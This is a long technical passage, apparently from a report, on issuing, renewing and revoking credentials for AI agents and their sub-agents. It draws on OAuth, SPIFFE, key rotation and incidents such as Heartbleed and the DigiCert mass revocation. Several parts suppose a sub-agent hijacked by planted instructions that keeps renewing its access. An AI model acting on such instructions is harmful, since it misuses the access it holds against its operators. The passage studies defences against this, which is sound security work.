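SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a standard for giving programs identities that they can prove, and SPIRE is the software that issues them. South suggests it as a model for agents because it replaces fixed secrets, such as API keys, with short-lived certificates that change automatically. The cycle works like this:

1. An operator registers the agent, listing facts that identify it, such as its machine, user account and container image (the package of software it runs from).
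2. When the agent asks for an identity, SPIRE compares the running program with the registration. This check is called attestation.
3. If they match, SPIRE issues a certificate for an hour.
4. About 30 minutes later it issues the next one, and so on for as long as the registration exists.

If planted instructions hijack sub-agent 17, it still passes attestation because it is the same program on the same machine under the same account. SPIRE will therefore give it 48 new certificates a day, so the expiry of each one doesn't slow it down. The one-hour lifetime only ensures that the agent loses access within an hour of somebody deleting its registration.

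Short-lived credentials protect better when the issuer checks, at each renewal, something that a compromise would change. The blog Unmitigated Risk (2017) describes a Microsoft product that used certificates lasting about 12 hours to separate computers on a network according to their health. Planted instructions change none of the facts that SPIRE normally checks about an agent, so the issuer needs evidence about the agent's behaviour. Besides checking the agent's configuration, the issuer could refuse renewal after too many blocked calls or require a heartbeat signed by a parent agent.

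If all 50 sub-agents run the same image under the same account, one registration may cover them all, and deleting it to stop one sub-agent also stops the other 49. Deployment software that registers every new container may also restore the registration a few seconds later. An operator needs a separate registration for each agent that might have to be stopped alone, and a list of barred agents that the deployment software will not register.

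The deletion also has to reach every system that issues credentials to the agent. Companies already use the SCIM (System for Cross-domain Identity Management) protocol to create and delete employees' accounts across many services. South describes an experimental extension that gives each agent its own record, so a single delete command could remove it everywhere.

None of this helps much if a barred agent can register again under a new name. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting agents to tools, relied for a time on a form of registration that allowed this, because any program could sign itself up without a link to an accountable person. The agent would still need a user's consent to reach that user's data, but South warns that people who see constant requests start approving them by reflex.

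### Refresh tokens

In OAuth, the refresh token has the same weakness. Suppose the coding agent has a refresh token that lasts 30 days and uses it every hour to get a one-hour access token. A thief who copies an access token can use it for an hour at most, but a thief who copies the refresh token can get 720 access tokens, so the refresh token is the credential worth protecting and revoking.

Using both tokens still makes sense because the agent sends them to different places. It shows its access token to every gateway it calls, and any of them might leak it. It sends the refresh token only to the issuer, which checks each use against its own records and can refuse at once. Gateways can check the self-contained access token quickly, and the issuer decides every hour whether to grant a new one.

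An issuer can detect a stolen refresh token by replacing the token at each use, as the core OAuth 2.0 standard suggests:

1. The agent holds refresh token A, and a thief copies it.
2. The thief trades A for an access token and a new refresh token, B. The issuer records that A is used up.
3. Half an hour later the agent presents A, because it has never seen B.
4. The issuer sees a used token. It cannot tell which caller is the thief, so it cancels B as well and refuses both until somebody authorises the agent again.

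The thief can still use the access token from step 2 until it expires. Detection also depends on the real agent presenting A again. If the agent has already finished its task, the thief can keep renewing for as long as the issuer allows. The method can also raise false alarms. If the network drops the issuer's reply, the agent never receives B, tries A again and looks like a thief. Fifty sub-agents sharing one refresh token would trigger a false alarm almost at once.

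South notes that long tasks may outlast the first access token and so need a secure way to refresh it. The 50 sub-agents finish in 20 minutes, so their issuer can give each a 25-minute access token and no refresh token, which means a thief can't renew a stolen token. The coding agent may need a refresh token if it supervises the work all day, but its issuer can set that token to expire at the end of the working day instead of after 30 days.

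### What renewal costs

If *N* agents each renew every *R* seconds, the issuer handles *N* / *R* renewals a second. Agents have to renew before their credentials run out. An agent with a credential of lifetime *L* that renews when time *T* is left renews every *L* − *T*, so

renewals per second = *N* / (*L* − *T*)

*T* is also the longest issuer outage that every agent is certain to survive. The table assumes 10,000 agents that renew halfway through.

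| Lifetime | Renewals per second | Outage that all agents survive | Longest exposure window, before clock error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5.6 | 30 minutes | 1 hour |
| 15 minutes | 22 | 7.5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 67 | 2.5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 1 minute | 333 | 30 seconds | 1 minute |

Signing takes little compute, as one processor core can produce thousands of signatures a second. Attestation, policy checks and logging take more. Even so, renewing tokens creates far less load than an online check on every call. The 50 sub-agents, at one call a second each, would have generated 180,000 checks an hour, but if they ran all day on one-hour tokens they would renew only 100 times an hour. The renewal load doesn't grow with the number of calls or gateways.

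Replacing agents also adds load, because every new agent needs a first credential. If the 10,000 agents live for 20 minutes each, about eight start every second, regardless of how long their tokens last. A job that starts 50 sub-agents at once will also have all 50 renewing their credentials at once, unless the software adds a random delay.

Dependence on the issuer is the more serious drawback. Suppose the issuer goes down for 45 minutes when agents hold one-hour tokens with between 30 and 60 minutes left, spread evenly. Half of the agents would stop working before the outage ends. With five-minute tokens, all of them would stop within five minutes.

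If agents with one-hour tokens renew every 10 minutes, they can all survive a 50-minute outage, but the issuer has to handle 17 renewals a second instead of 5.6. No agent can work through an outage longer than the lifetime of its credential, so an operator who relies on expiry alone for a five-minute exposure window has to keep every issuer outage under five minutes. For comparison, an issuer with 99.999 per cent availability is down for about five minutes in a whole year.

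In the scheme Topalovic and colleagues proposed, a site fetched a new four-day certificate every day, so it always had about three days of validity left, and an attacker would have had to block the CA for days. The same attack on an issuer of five-minute tokens starts stopping agents after two and a half minutes. The attacker doesn't need a stolen key, and operators can't set expiry to fail open in an emergency.

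Their batch signing suggests a partial remedy. An issuer could sign the next few hours of tokens in advance, each with its own start time, and leave them on a simple distribution server that gives each agent its next token when it is due. To revoke an agent's access, the operator deletes its remaining tokens from that server. Agents could then keep working while the issuer was down. However, the distribution server would have to stay up, and a thief who broke into it could take several hours' worth of tokens.

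### Outages from expiry, renewal and clocks

Expired certificates have stopped large services for hours. On 6 December 2018, a certificate expired in network software that Ericsson had supplied to mobile operators. The British operator O2, whose network carried about 32 million customers, lost mobile data and did not restore 4G until the next morning.

A renewed certificate has to be installed before the old one expires. On 22 February 2013, Microsoft's cloud storage service lost encrypted connections worldwide for nearly 12 hours. According to Microsoft, staff had obtained the new certificates weeks earlier and put them into a software release, but nobody had marked the release as urgent, so other updates went ahead of it and the old certificates expired before it was deployed.

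A year before, a date error had stopped Microsoft's cloud from creating certificates. On 29 February 2012, the software on each new virtual machine tried to make a certificate valid for one year by adding one to the year, which gave 29 February 2013, a date that doesn't exist. Microsoft needed more than a day to restore service everywhere.

Wrong clocks can also cause valid credentials to be rejected. In November 2012, two public time servers at the US Naval Observatory gave the year as 2000 for about 50 minutes. Some company networks that set their clocks by those servers stopped accepting logins, because their login tickets are only valid within a few minutes of the right time. A tool gateway that accepts five-minute tokens is just as sensitive. If its clock is six minutes fast and it allows no grace period, it rejects every token, including one the issuer signed a second ago. If its clock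 is six minutes slow, new tokens appear to have been issued in the future.

None of these incidents involved a credential that lasted minutes, and not all of them are evidence against short lifetimes. People forget a task they do once a year. If a software release had to carry a new certificate every hour, someone would notice on the first day that the certificate was in the wrong release. Unmitigated Risk says that frequent renewal needs a different kind of system from occasional renewal, though the blog concedes that administrators find the prospect scary. Frequent renewal probably makes forgotten certificates rare, but it leaves much less time to repair a failure. A faulty date calculation in an issuer of one-hour tokens would stop every agent in the company within an hour.

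### Limits by number of uses

A fast agent can do a lot within even a short credential lifetime. In South's example, an analyst tells an agent that manages an advertising budget to move money to wherever it gets the most clicks. Within seconds, the agent makes hundreds of calls to pause campaigns, change bids and transfer funds. A five-minute token would expire long after the damage was done, so South favours a limit on operations.

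The issuer writes a limit into the token, say 100 calls, along with the usual expiry time. The verifier adds one to a count for that token at each call and rejects the token once the count reaches the limit. If an agent makes *c* calls a second, and its token has *s* seconds and *u* uses left when the issuer decides to revoke it, the agent can make at most

min(*c* × *s*, *u*)

further calls, leaving clock error aside. For a one-hour token with 35 minutes left, at one call a second, time alone allows 2,100 calls. A limit of 100 holds the total to 100, and it still does if a thief makes calls 50 times as fast.

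A single gateway can keep the count in its own memory. Several gateways can avoid a shared count by each enforcing part of the limit. If four gateways allow 25 uses each, the total cannot exceed 100, and no traffic needs to pass between them. But an agent that needs only one tool has to stop after 25 calls, with 75 unused. The count also has to survive a restart, because if a gateway starts again from zero, a thief gets the full allowance a second time.

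Use limits also change the renewal load. If 10,000 agents each make one call a second with 100-use tokens, each token lasts 100 seconds and the issuer handles 100 renewals a second, more than with five-minute tokens that agents renew halfway through. But idle agents don't need renewals, and an agent that suddenly makes calls 20 times as fast has to renew 20 times as often. The issuer can detect that change directly, which it couldn't do with tokens limited only by time.

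If the issuer automatically grants another 100 calls whenever the agent asks, the limit doesn't cap the total. It only gives the issuer regular chances to refuse. To cap the total, the issuer needs to set a budget for the whole task, perhaps 400 calls for one directory of the library job, and require approval from a person or a stricter check for anything above it.

Choosing a call limit is hard because a model may take a different route each time it does the same job. The advertising agent needs hundreds of calls, so its limit would have to be at least that high, and a hijacked agent could use them all for transfers. A single limit also counts reading a file the same as sending money. Separate limits for each tool work better. The same token could allow 300 bid changes and two transfers, with a maximum amount for each transfer.

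## Rotating keys and replacing credentials in bulk

Expiry times and usage limits retire credentials one at a time. But a stolen signing key, or a bug that many agents share, can force an issuer to replace thousands of credentials at once, and the new ones have to work before the old ones stop. Rotation is the planned replacement of a key, with a period when both the old and new keys work.

### A planned rotation

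An issuer publishes its public keys in a key set, a file at a fixed web address that gives each key an identifier. Every token names the key that signed it, so a gateway can pick the right one from its cached copy of the set. Suppose gateways cache the set for an hour, tokens last an hour, and clocks are wrong by up to two minutes. The issuer can replace key A with key B without interrupting any agent:

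1. At 9:00 it creates B and publishes B's public half beside A's. It still signs with A.
2. It waits an hour, until every gateway has downloaded a set that contains B.
3. At 10:00 it starts signing with B and destroys A's private half. Gateways accept tokens from both keys.
4. It waits for the last token signed with A to expire, which takes until 11:02 on the slowest clock.
5. At 11:02 it removes A from the key set.
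6. By 12:02 the last cached copy that contains A has run out.

The whole rotation takes 2*C* + *L* + *e*, where *C* is the cache time, *L* is the token lifetime and *e* is the clock error. Here, that is three hours and two minutes.

Skipping either wait causes an outage. If the issuer signed with B at 9:00, a gateway that had refreshed its copy at 8:59 would reject good tokens for up to 59 minutes. Many gateways avoid this by downloading the set again when a token has an unknown identifier. But an attacker can then trigger repeated downloads by sending tokens with made-up identifiers, so gateways need to limit how often they download the set.

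### How a cached key set keeps a stolen key alive

If a thief has stolen A, the issuer has to skip the overlap and remove A from the key set at once. But a gateway that refreshed its copy of the set a minute earlier will trust A for another 59 minutes. The thief can keep forging tokens until the gateway drops A, at which point it rejects all of them.

The exposure window for a stolen issuer key is therefore how long gateways cache the key set, however short the tokens' lifetimes. If a company cuts token lifetimes from an hour to five minutes but lets gateways cache the key set for a day, the window is still a day.

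Gateway software can lengthen the window. A gateway that keeps using its last copy when a download fails will accept A for as long as an attacker blocks the download. A gateway that adds new keys to its cache without deleting those missing from the download may accept A until somebody restarts it. To prevent both, a gateway should replace the whole set of keys at each download and refuse to use a copy beyond a maximum age.

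The legitimate tokens that A signed fail too. If 10,000 agents hold them, they all need new ones immediately, and an issuer that can handle 67 renewals a second will take two and a half minutes to serve them. Gateways will also reject the new tokens until they download B. An issuer can avoid that second delay by always publishing a spare public key in advance and keeping the matching private key offline. Agents also need a way to prove their identity that doesn't depend on A, or they cannot ask for new tokens.

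### Revoking one agent, a class or everything

Rotating an agent's own key affects far less. The agent creates a new key pair, the issuer signs a credential for it, the agent starts using the new credential, and the issuer revokes the old one. Gateways don't need a new key set, because they trust the issuer's key and read the agent's key from its credential.

An issuer sometimes needs to revoke the credentials of a class of agents that share a flaw. Suppose 2,000 agents use a release of a file-reading tool that is found to write their keys into a log. The issuer could look up and revoke each credential individually. If it has planned ahead, it can instead use an epoch, a version number that it writes into every token of a class. Each gateway stores the lowest epoch it may accept for that class and rejects any token below it. Raising that minimum from 7 to 8 stops all 2,000 agents with one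 change.

| Act | Credentials that stop working | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating an agent's key and revoking its old credential | One agent's | A thief has copied that agent's key |
| Raising a class's epoch | Those of every agent in the class | The agents share a flawed model, prompt or tool |
| Withdrawing the issuer's key | Everything the key signed | A thief has copied the issuer's key |

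Gateways cache the minimum epoch, so old tokens can keep working until the cache expires. The issuer must give epoch 8 only to agents that have the repaired tool and, in this example, new keys, because a thief with an old key could otherwise request a fresh token. The issuer also has to choose the classes before it knows what will go wrong. If tokens record the model and the prompt but not the tool release, no epoch covers the faulty tool, and the issuer must either find the affected agents individually or stop a much larger group.

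Website certificates also do not record what software a server runs, so when Heartbleed was disclosed in 2014, no CA could have identified the affected certificates from its own records.

### How slowly people acted after Heartbleed

Heartbleed, a bug in OpenSSL, let a visitor send a server a very short message, claim that it was up to 64 KB long, and receive that much of the server's memory in reply, sometimes including the private key. The server kept no record of the exchange, so after the disclosure on 7 April 2014, every owner of an affected server had reason to assume that the key had been stolen. Owners needed to patch the software, get a certificate for a new key and revoke the old certificate.

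In *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues treated the Heartbleed disclosure as a natural experiment, because it gave many people the same reason to revoke on the same day. From 28 roughly weekly scans between October 2013 and April 2014, they collected 628,692 valid certificates belonging to the million most popular domains. They then probed the servers for two optional features that indicated the affected OpenSSL series even after the owner had patched it. The test recognised 98.1 per cent of a group of servers that another team had found vulnerable two days after the disclosure. It would wrongly include servers upgraded directly from an older, safe version to the patched one.

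The team found 107,712 certificates on servers that had been vulnerable. Three weeks after the disclosure, owners had replaced 26.7 per cent of them and revoked fewer than 13 per cent. Only about 10 per cent of the vulnerable sites had still not patched their software.

Many owners who replaced a certificate did not revoke the old one. Zhang and colleagues found this in 60 per cent of the 36,781 replacements they attributed to Heartbleed. A thief could keep using the unrevoked certificates, and a fifth of them had at least two years left before they expired.

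After Heartbleed, some owners put the old key into the new certificate, so a stolen key still worked even if they revoked the old certificate, as Netcraft pointed out in *keys left unchanged in many heartbleed replacement certificates*. Zhang and colleagues put the share of such replacements at 4.1 per cent, although the 912 certificates they counted are only 2.5 per cent of the 36,781. Outside emergencies, the share reached 53 per cent, partly because administrators resubmitted their old certificate requests to the CA.

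The researchers fitted a curve to the share of vulnerable certificates that owners had not revoked after *x* days:

0.830 + 0.179 *e*^(−0.073*x*)

The second term halves every nine and a half days, while the first is constant. If the trend had continued, owners would never have revoked about 83 per cent of the certificates. Three weeks of data cannot establish that, but the curve suggests that most of the owners who were going to revoke did so early.

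CAs published revocation lists often enough to keep up, since 95 per cent of the lists were less than a day old. Revocations fell sharply every weekend, which suggests that people caused the delay, though the data cannot separate website administrators from CA staff. Of the seven administrators who answered an informal survey, the few who had both replaced and revoked their certificates did so within 48 hours. Others thought their data was not sensitive enough to require it, used the certificate only internally, or believed that patching quickly had been enough, although the bug had by then been in OpenSSL for two years.

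Mutton (2014) reports in *Certificate revocation* that owners across the whole Web revoked more than 80,000 certificates in the first week. Cloudflare, a CDN company that manages certificates for its customers, revoked the largest batch in the study, 19,384 certificates on 16 April. It could replace and revoke them without asking thousands of site owners to do anything, and a company that runs its own agents is in a similar position. Dumitraș (2014), a co-author of the study, wrote that the wider system was "ill prepared for handling mass revocations".

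These figures measure precaution more than harm. A separate study that Zhang and colleagues cite found no sign that anyone had exploited the bug before the disclosure, so many of the unrevoked keys may never have leaked, though their owners could not know that.

### Deadlines for revocation

CAs have fixed times within which they must act on all but the shortest-lived certificates. The current rules of the CA/Browser Forum depend on the reason:

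| Reason | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The customer asks, a thief has the key, or the CA's check of who controls the domain was unreliable | 24 hours |
| Misuse, false information, a breach of the customer's agreement, or another breach of the issuing rules | 5 days, and preferably 24 hours |
| Any of several faults in an intermediate CA's certificate, including a stolen key | 7 days |

The five-day limit comes from a ballot that Wayne Thayer of Mozilla proposed to the CA/Browser Forum (2018). Under the present wording, the limit probably covers a flaw like Heartbleed, which exposes keys without proof that anyone took them. CAs cannot use suspension as a stopgap, because the rules forbid them to list a website's certificate as suspended.

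Rivest did not settle who besides the owner should be able to report a stolen key. Under these rules anyone may report a problem. The CA has 24 hours to investigate and reply, and it decides whether to revoke. A company that runs agents could do the same by letting any tool provider report a suspicious credential and having the company's security team decide whether to revoke it.

CAs must also have a plan for mass revocation. Since December 2025, they have had to state publicly that they have one and test it every year. The plan must set out what triggers it, which steps can be automated, who does the rest, and how the CA will contact its customers. The tests may be tabletop exercises and may not revoke live certificates, so a CA can pass its annual test without learning whether its customers can replace their certificates in time.

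### Let's Encrypt and three million certificates

Before a CA issues a certificate, it must look for records in which the domain's owner names the CAs allowed to issue one. If it last checked more than eight hours earlier, it must check again. Let's Encrypt's *2020.02.29 CAA Rechecking Bug* (2020) describes how, when a request covered several domains that needed a second check, its software checked one of them several times and skipped the rest.

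Let's Encrypt staff confirmed the bug at 03:08 on 29 February 2020, stopped issuing certificates two minutes later and had a fix running by 05:22. Preliminary findings suggested the bug was seven months old. In a notice to customers, Let's Encrypt (2020) reported 3,048,289 affected certificates, about 2.6 per cent of those in use. The rules required it to revoke them by 03:00 on 5 March.

Customers replaced more than 1.7 million certificates in under 48 hours. Shortly before the deadline, Let's Encrypt announced that it would revoke the 1,706,505 certificates it was confident customers had replaced, plus 445 more whose domains had records forbidding it to issue certificates. Together these were 56 per cent of the affected certificates. It left the rest alone because it expected that more than a million were still in use and that revoking them would break too many sites. They would expire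 within 90 days anyway.

Those 445 certificates, about one in 7,000, were the only ones known to conflict with an owner's wishes when staff found the bug. Let's Encrypt accepted a small security risk and broke a deadline because meeting it would certainly have damaged over a million sites. That was probably the right decision, but it shows that an issuer may break a revocation rule when the rule covers enough credentials.

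Korzhitskii and Carlsson, in *Revocation Statuses on the Internet*, happened to be tracking certificates that expired between 2 March and 1 April 2020. Of those on Let's Encrypt's published list, 773,128 were revoked before they expired and 297,242 were not. Some of the unrevoked certificates probably expired in the first days of March, before the revocations began, so the second figure probably overstates how many Let's Encrypt chose not to revoke.

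This response was much faster than the one to Heartbleed, probably mostly because of automated renewal. But ordinary renewal software acts when a certificate is close to expiry, so an early revocation does not trigger it. A newer feature, ACME Renewal Information (ARI), lets a CA publish a suggested renewal time for each certificate, and the software checks that time regularly. An issuer of agents' tokens could use the same signal to bring renewals forward before it withdraws a key. CAs now have less time than Let's Encrypt had, because the current rules require them to revoke within 24 hours after a faulty check of these records.

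### DigiCert and the court order

In July 2024 the CA DigiCert found that it had omitted an underscore from the start of a random value that some customers publish to prove control of a domain. The affected certificates numbered 83,267, and SecurityWeek (2024) put the number of customers at about 6,800. Because the fault lay in domain validation, the deadline was 24 hours. The timeline comes from Rowley (2024), in *DigiCert*, the company's public incident report, with all times in UTC:

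| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 July, 02:17 | DigiCert files its first report of the fault |
| 29 July, 22:36 | It tells customers that it will revoke within 24 hours |
| 30 July, 11:33 | It learns that a customer has asked a court to stop it |
| 30 July, 19:01 | The court forbids the revocation |
| 30 July, 19:52 | DigiCert postpones all the revocations, to 120 hours at most |
| 3 August, about 19:30 | It has revoked every affected website certificate |

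The whole process took about 117 hours, counted from the notice to customers. DigiCert started counting when it had the list of serial numbers, about 20 hours after its first report. Rowley acknowledged that the rules were ambiguous on this point.

The order came from a case brought by one customer, Alegeus Technologies. DigiCert later confirmed that its agreement with Alegeus allowed it to revoke under the industry's rules, but this did not prevent the order. In its notices to customers, DigiCert (2024) explained the delay more broadly, saying that some operators of critical infrastructure could not replace their certificates without interrupting services.

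DigiCert then tried to identify the customers with exceptional circumstances. After it announced that a delay was possible, customers sent in so many claims that staff could not review them before the new deadline. So DigiCert gave the extra time to everyone except customers who reported that they had finished replacing their certificates.

Rowley mainly blamed a lack of automation. Some customers also missed the notices because they took the email for phishing or never logged in to see the banner on DigiCert's website. One participant in the public discussion argued that the company should have revoked first and told customers afterwards, which would have left no time for a lawsuit. It would also have cut off any hospitals, banks or power companies among the critical operators without warning.

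A Google Chrome representative replied that Chrome had no authority to grant exceptions, that DigiCert was best placed to weigh the risks, and that a delay was not by itself a reason to punish a CA. He also suggested that some mass revocations could be avoided if customers proved control of a domain by several methods. If one of three methods turned out to be faulty, the other two might still justify the certificate. An issuer could apply this to agents by recording several independent facts at attestation, such as the machine, the container image and a parent agent's signature. A flaw in one check would then not automatically force the issuer to replace every credential.

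The incident report ended with a single action, to support ARI, due on 19 January 2038. DigiCert corrected the date to December 2024. Another participant pointed out that most customers had no automation, so ARI could do little for them.

### The stolen Drift tokens

Drift is a chat agent, owned by Salesloft, that businesses connect to their customer databases and email. Drift stores an OAuth token from each business that gives it this access. According to an Okta blog post, thieves got into Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, moved from there into Drift's cloud systems, and copied the tokens of more than 700 organisations.

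In August, the thieves used the tokens to take business contacts, customer records and more keys from services such as Salesforce, a widely used customer database. Many of the tokens were months old but still valid, so the services accepted the requests as ordinary Drift traffic. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens that connected Drift to Salesforce on 20 August, 12 days after the first known use. Salesforce had issued those tokens and could cancel them together, so most of the delay was probably in detecting the theft.

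Each organisation had its own token and could have revoked it without affecting the others, but had no reason to until somebody noticed the theft. Keeping credentials separate limits the disruption a revocation causes, but does little to prevent a bulk theft if one company stores them all in the same place.

Okta says the security organisation OWASP estimates that credentials stay active for an average of 47 days after they are no longer needed. Okta also says that 51 per cent of organisations have no formal process for revoking long-lived secrets. Okta sells software for this problem and does not explain how either figure was measured. The certificates left unrevoked after Heartbleed are better evidence of how long exposed keys stay usable, though they come from websites in 2014.

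### Why shared credentials make people hesitate

Website owners often use one certificate on many machines, and replacing it means finding them all. Zhang and colleagues give the example of the mobile site of ScotRail, the Scottish rail company. All but one of its servers switched to a new certificate after 10 February 2014, and the last one kept using the old certificate until 28 April. If the company had revoked the old certificate in February, that server would have presented a revoked certificate for eleven weeks.

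Operators face the same problem when several agents use one key for a paid service. Suppose that stopping an agent by mistake costs $200 in lost work, and that a real theft would cost $20,000 if nobody revoked the key. With *n* agents on the key, revoking is worthwhile when the probability *p* of a theft satisfies

*p* × 20,000 > *n* × 200

An operator whose agent has its own key should revoke it if the chance that it has been stolen is above 1 per cent. If 50 agents share the key, the threshold rises to 50 per cent, and waiting for better evidence becomes reasonable. A shared key may also give a thief access to more, which lowers the threshold, but stopping 50 agents causes immediate and certain disruption, while the theft is only suspected.

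Sharing a key also makes a leak more likely and harder to trace. If each agent has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking its key in a given month, a key shared by 50 agents has a 4.9 per cent chance of leaking. The service's logs show the same identity for every call, so the operator cannot tell which agent leaked it.

The operator can replace a shared key with a separate key for each agent before an emergency, using the same overlap as in a planned rotation. It issues the new keys, leaves the shared one working, and watches the service's logs for further use of it. An agent that runs only at the end of the month may not show up in the logs for weeks. Once every known agent has switched to its own key, any call that still uses the shared key comes from either a forgotten program or a thief.

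## Online token checks and pushed revocation events

An issuer that gives each agent its own credential can revoke one without stopping the others, but the revocation still has to reach the gateways. With a status list, it reaches them when they next fetch the list, which may be minutes later. For faster revocation, a gateway can query the issuer about a token each time an agent presents it, or the issuer can notify the gateways as soon as it revokes a token. OAuth and related standards define separate messages for these two methods.

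### Giving up a token

To revoke an OAuth token, sub-agent 17 identifies itself to the issuer and sends the token. The issuer confirms that it issued the token to that agent, then invalidates it. Lodderstedt and colleagues specify that the issuer must refuse requests from anyone else, so a security team that finds the token in a log cannot revoke it this way without posing as the agent.

The issuer reports success for a revocation request even if the token was already invalid. If it replies that the service is unavailable, the token still exists and the agent has to try again. A sub-agent that sends the request and shuts down without reading the reply may leave a working token behind.

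A request to revoke one token may also cancel others, depending on the issuer. If an agent asks to revoke a refresh token, an issuer that can revoke access tokens should also cancel those from the same grant. If the agent asks to revoke only an access token, the issuer may leave the refresh token working, and the agent can use it to get another access token.

None of this reaches a gateway that checks self-contained tokens locally. Lodderstedt and colleagues noted in 2013 that an issuer could contact verifiers directly for immediate revocation, but no standard for such messages existed yet.

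### Asking the issuer on each call

The standard way for a gateway to ask about a token comes from Richer (2015), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection*. When sub-agent 17 makes a call:

1. The gateway sends the token to the issuer, along with the gateway's own credentials.
2. The issuer checks the token's signature and expiry time, whether it has revoked the token, and whether this gateway may accept it.
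3. The issuer replies that the token is active, often adding its permissions and expiry time, or replies only that it is not active.
4. The gateway passes the call on or rejects it.

The gateway has to authenticate itself because an attacker could otherwise submit guessed tokens until one came back as active. For a similar reason, the issuer should not explain why a token is inactive. It gives the same answer whether the token has expired, was revoked, never existed or is one the gateway has no permission to ask about. An operator who gives a gateway the wrong permissions could therefore mistake the result for a mass revocation.

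Introspection also works for self-contained tokens if the issuer records revocations. Otherwise, the issuer can only repeat checks that the gateway could make itself.

Richer allows gateways to cache the answers, but not past the token's expiry time. If a gateway caches each answer for 60 seconds, the 50 sub-agents cause at most 3,000 checks an hour instead of 180,000. But a revoked token can then keep working for up to a minute, long enough for sub-agent 17 to make 60 more calls. Richer suggests that highly sensitive services turn caching off.

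The cache lifetime also determines how long gateways can work without the issuer. With a 60-second cache, an issuer outage affects every agent within a minute, sooner than with five-minute tokens that agents renew halfway through. Richer does not specify whether a gateway should accept or reject calls once its cache expires, so the operator has to choose.

Introspection has the same privacy problem as OCSP, since the issuer learns which agent called which gateway and when. As with status lists, this matters mainly for credentials that a third party issued to a person.

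### Ending all of a user's tokens

Neither message helps a security team that wants to cut off a user immediately but has none of the user's tokens. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a request for this case. A security tool, or the identity provider through which a company's employees log in, sends the issuer a user's identifier, such as an email address. The issuer must revoke all of that user's refresh tokens and make the user log in again before it issues new ones. It should also invalidate access tokens, but this is optional because it may be impossible with self-contained tokens. Parecki suggests a status list for those.

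The issuer's success code means only that revocation has begun. A security team that assumes the user is already locked out may be wrong until the last access token expires. The issuer can send a separate notice when revocation is complete, but it doesn't have to.

Requiring a new login protects people better than agents, because a thief who has stolen a person's token usually can't repeat the person's login. An agent logs in with a key, so a thief who has that key can log in again at once, as can an agent hijacked by planted instructions. The issuer would therefore also have to bar the agent from renewal. Whether cutting off the developer also cuts off her 50 sub-agents depends on how the issuer records the delegation chain.

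Some issuers may not support this request. Parecki's draft was an individual submission with no formal standing at the IETF, and it expired in August 2026.

| Message | Who sends it to the issuer | What it ends | What may go on working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation request | The agent | One token, sometimes with related ones | Self-contained access tokens that gateways check locally |
| Introspection | The gateway | Nothing, since it only reports a token's status | Tokens at gateways that don't ask, or that use a cached answer |
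| Global revocation | A security tool or identity provider | All of a user's refresh tokens | Access tokens, until they expire |

### Notices from the issuer to the gateway

Issuers now have a standard way to notify verifiers of security events such as revocation. *OpenID Shared Signals Framework Specification 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Cappalli and colleagues, 2025) defines how one organisation sends signed notices of these events to another. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (CAEP; Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines the events themselves, which cover "human or robotic users", devices and sessions.

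The event that matters most here is "session revoked". If the issuer revokes sub-agent 17's token at 10:25, it signs a small token of its own with these fields:

| Field | Content | What the gateway does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The authorization server's address | Checks that it matches the sender it registered with |
| Audience | The gateway's identifier | Checks that the notice is meant for it |
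| Event identifier and signing time | A unique value, and 10:25 | Recognises duplicates |
| Subject | The issuer and identifier of sub-agent 17's token | Finds the token to reject |
| Event | "Session revoked", with an optional time and reason | Rejects the token from now on |

Tulshibagwale and colleagues forbid an expiry time in the notice so that software cannot confuse it with an access token. The notice gives the time of the revocation separately from the signing time, so a gateway can see how long the issuer took to react. The two times are 168 seconds apart in Cappalli and Tulshibagwale's sample event, but that figure is an illustration, not a measurement.

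The subject of a revocation event can be a single token, a user, a device, or a combination. An event that names a user and a device ends every session that matches both, but only if the gateway supports every part of the subject. Suppose an issuer adds a part called "agent" to distinguish a developer's coding agent from her laptop. A gateway that doesn't support it might ignore it and cut off the developer everywhere. The issuer can mark the part as critical, but then a gateway that doesn't support it must discard the whole event, and the agent's token keeps working. Naming the individual token avoids both outcomes, as long as the issuer gave the token an identifier, which the token standard does not require.

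CAEP also covers milder measures than revocation. The issuer can report that a token's claims have changed, for example to read-only access, or that an agent's risk level has risen from low to high. A gateway could respond to the higher risk by letting sub-agent 17 read files but not commit them. A separate event reports changes to credentials, including when a certificate is revoked, and identifies the certificate by serial number.

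### Push, poll and acknowledgement

To receive events, a gateway must first create a stream by registering with the issuer and listing the events it wants. The issuer replies with a list of the events it will send, which may be fewer. Under push delivery, the issuer posts each notice to a web address the gateway provides. Under poll delivery, which is the default, the gateway asks the issuer for new notices. The issuer can hold that request open until it has one, so polling need not be slow. Polling also suits gateways behind a firewall, because it requires only outgoing connections from the gateway.

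A gateway that receives a pushed notice checks it, stores it and then acknowledges it. A polling gateway acknowledges notices by listing their identifiers in its next request, and the issuer stops resending them. If no acknowledgement arrives, the issuer can send the notice again.

An acknowledgement confirms only that the gateway received the notice, so the gateway may still accept the token. Tulshibagwale and colleagues let each deployment decide whether its gateway must act on a notice or may treat it as information. An operator can check by presenting a revoked token and seeing whether the gateway accepts it.

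Microsoft's Entra identity service applies the same principle in a large system called Continuous Access Evaluation. CyberDefenders' *Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP)* explains that this system is a separate implementation from the open profile. Microsoft said in 2025 that a revocation could take up to 15 minutes to take effect, and that sessions supporting the system could use access tokens valid for up to 28 hours. Ordinary tokens last about an hour. The 15-minute maximum is only two minutes shorter than the status list's window in the earlier example, though most events probably arrive much sooner. With the longer tokens, a lost event could also leave access open for more than a day instead of an hour.

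Its coverage of software that runs without a human user was narrow in 2025. It covered a company's own applications when they called Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's business data, but not managed identities. Microsoft creates these identities for programs running in its cloud, so an agent using one would have kept its access until its token expired. Microsoft may have widened the coverage since.

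### How notices go missing

A gateway can check the age of a status list and refuse one that is too old, but when a stream has carried no notices for an hour, the gateway can't tell whether the issuer revoked nothing or the connection is broken. Tulshibagwale and colleagues let the gateway test the stream by requesting a verification event, which the issuer sends down the same stream. If a gateway asks every minute and waits up to 30 seconds for the reply, it notices a broken stream within about 90 seconds and can switch to introspection or a status list. Issuers don't have to offer the test, and they can refuse requests that come too often.

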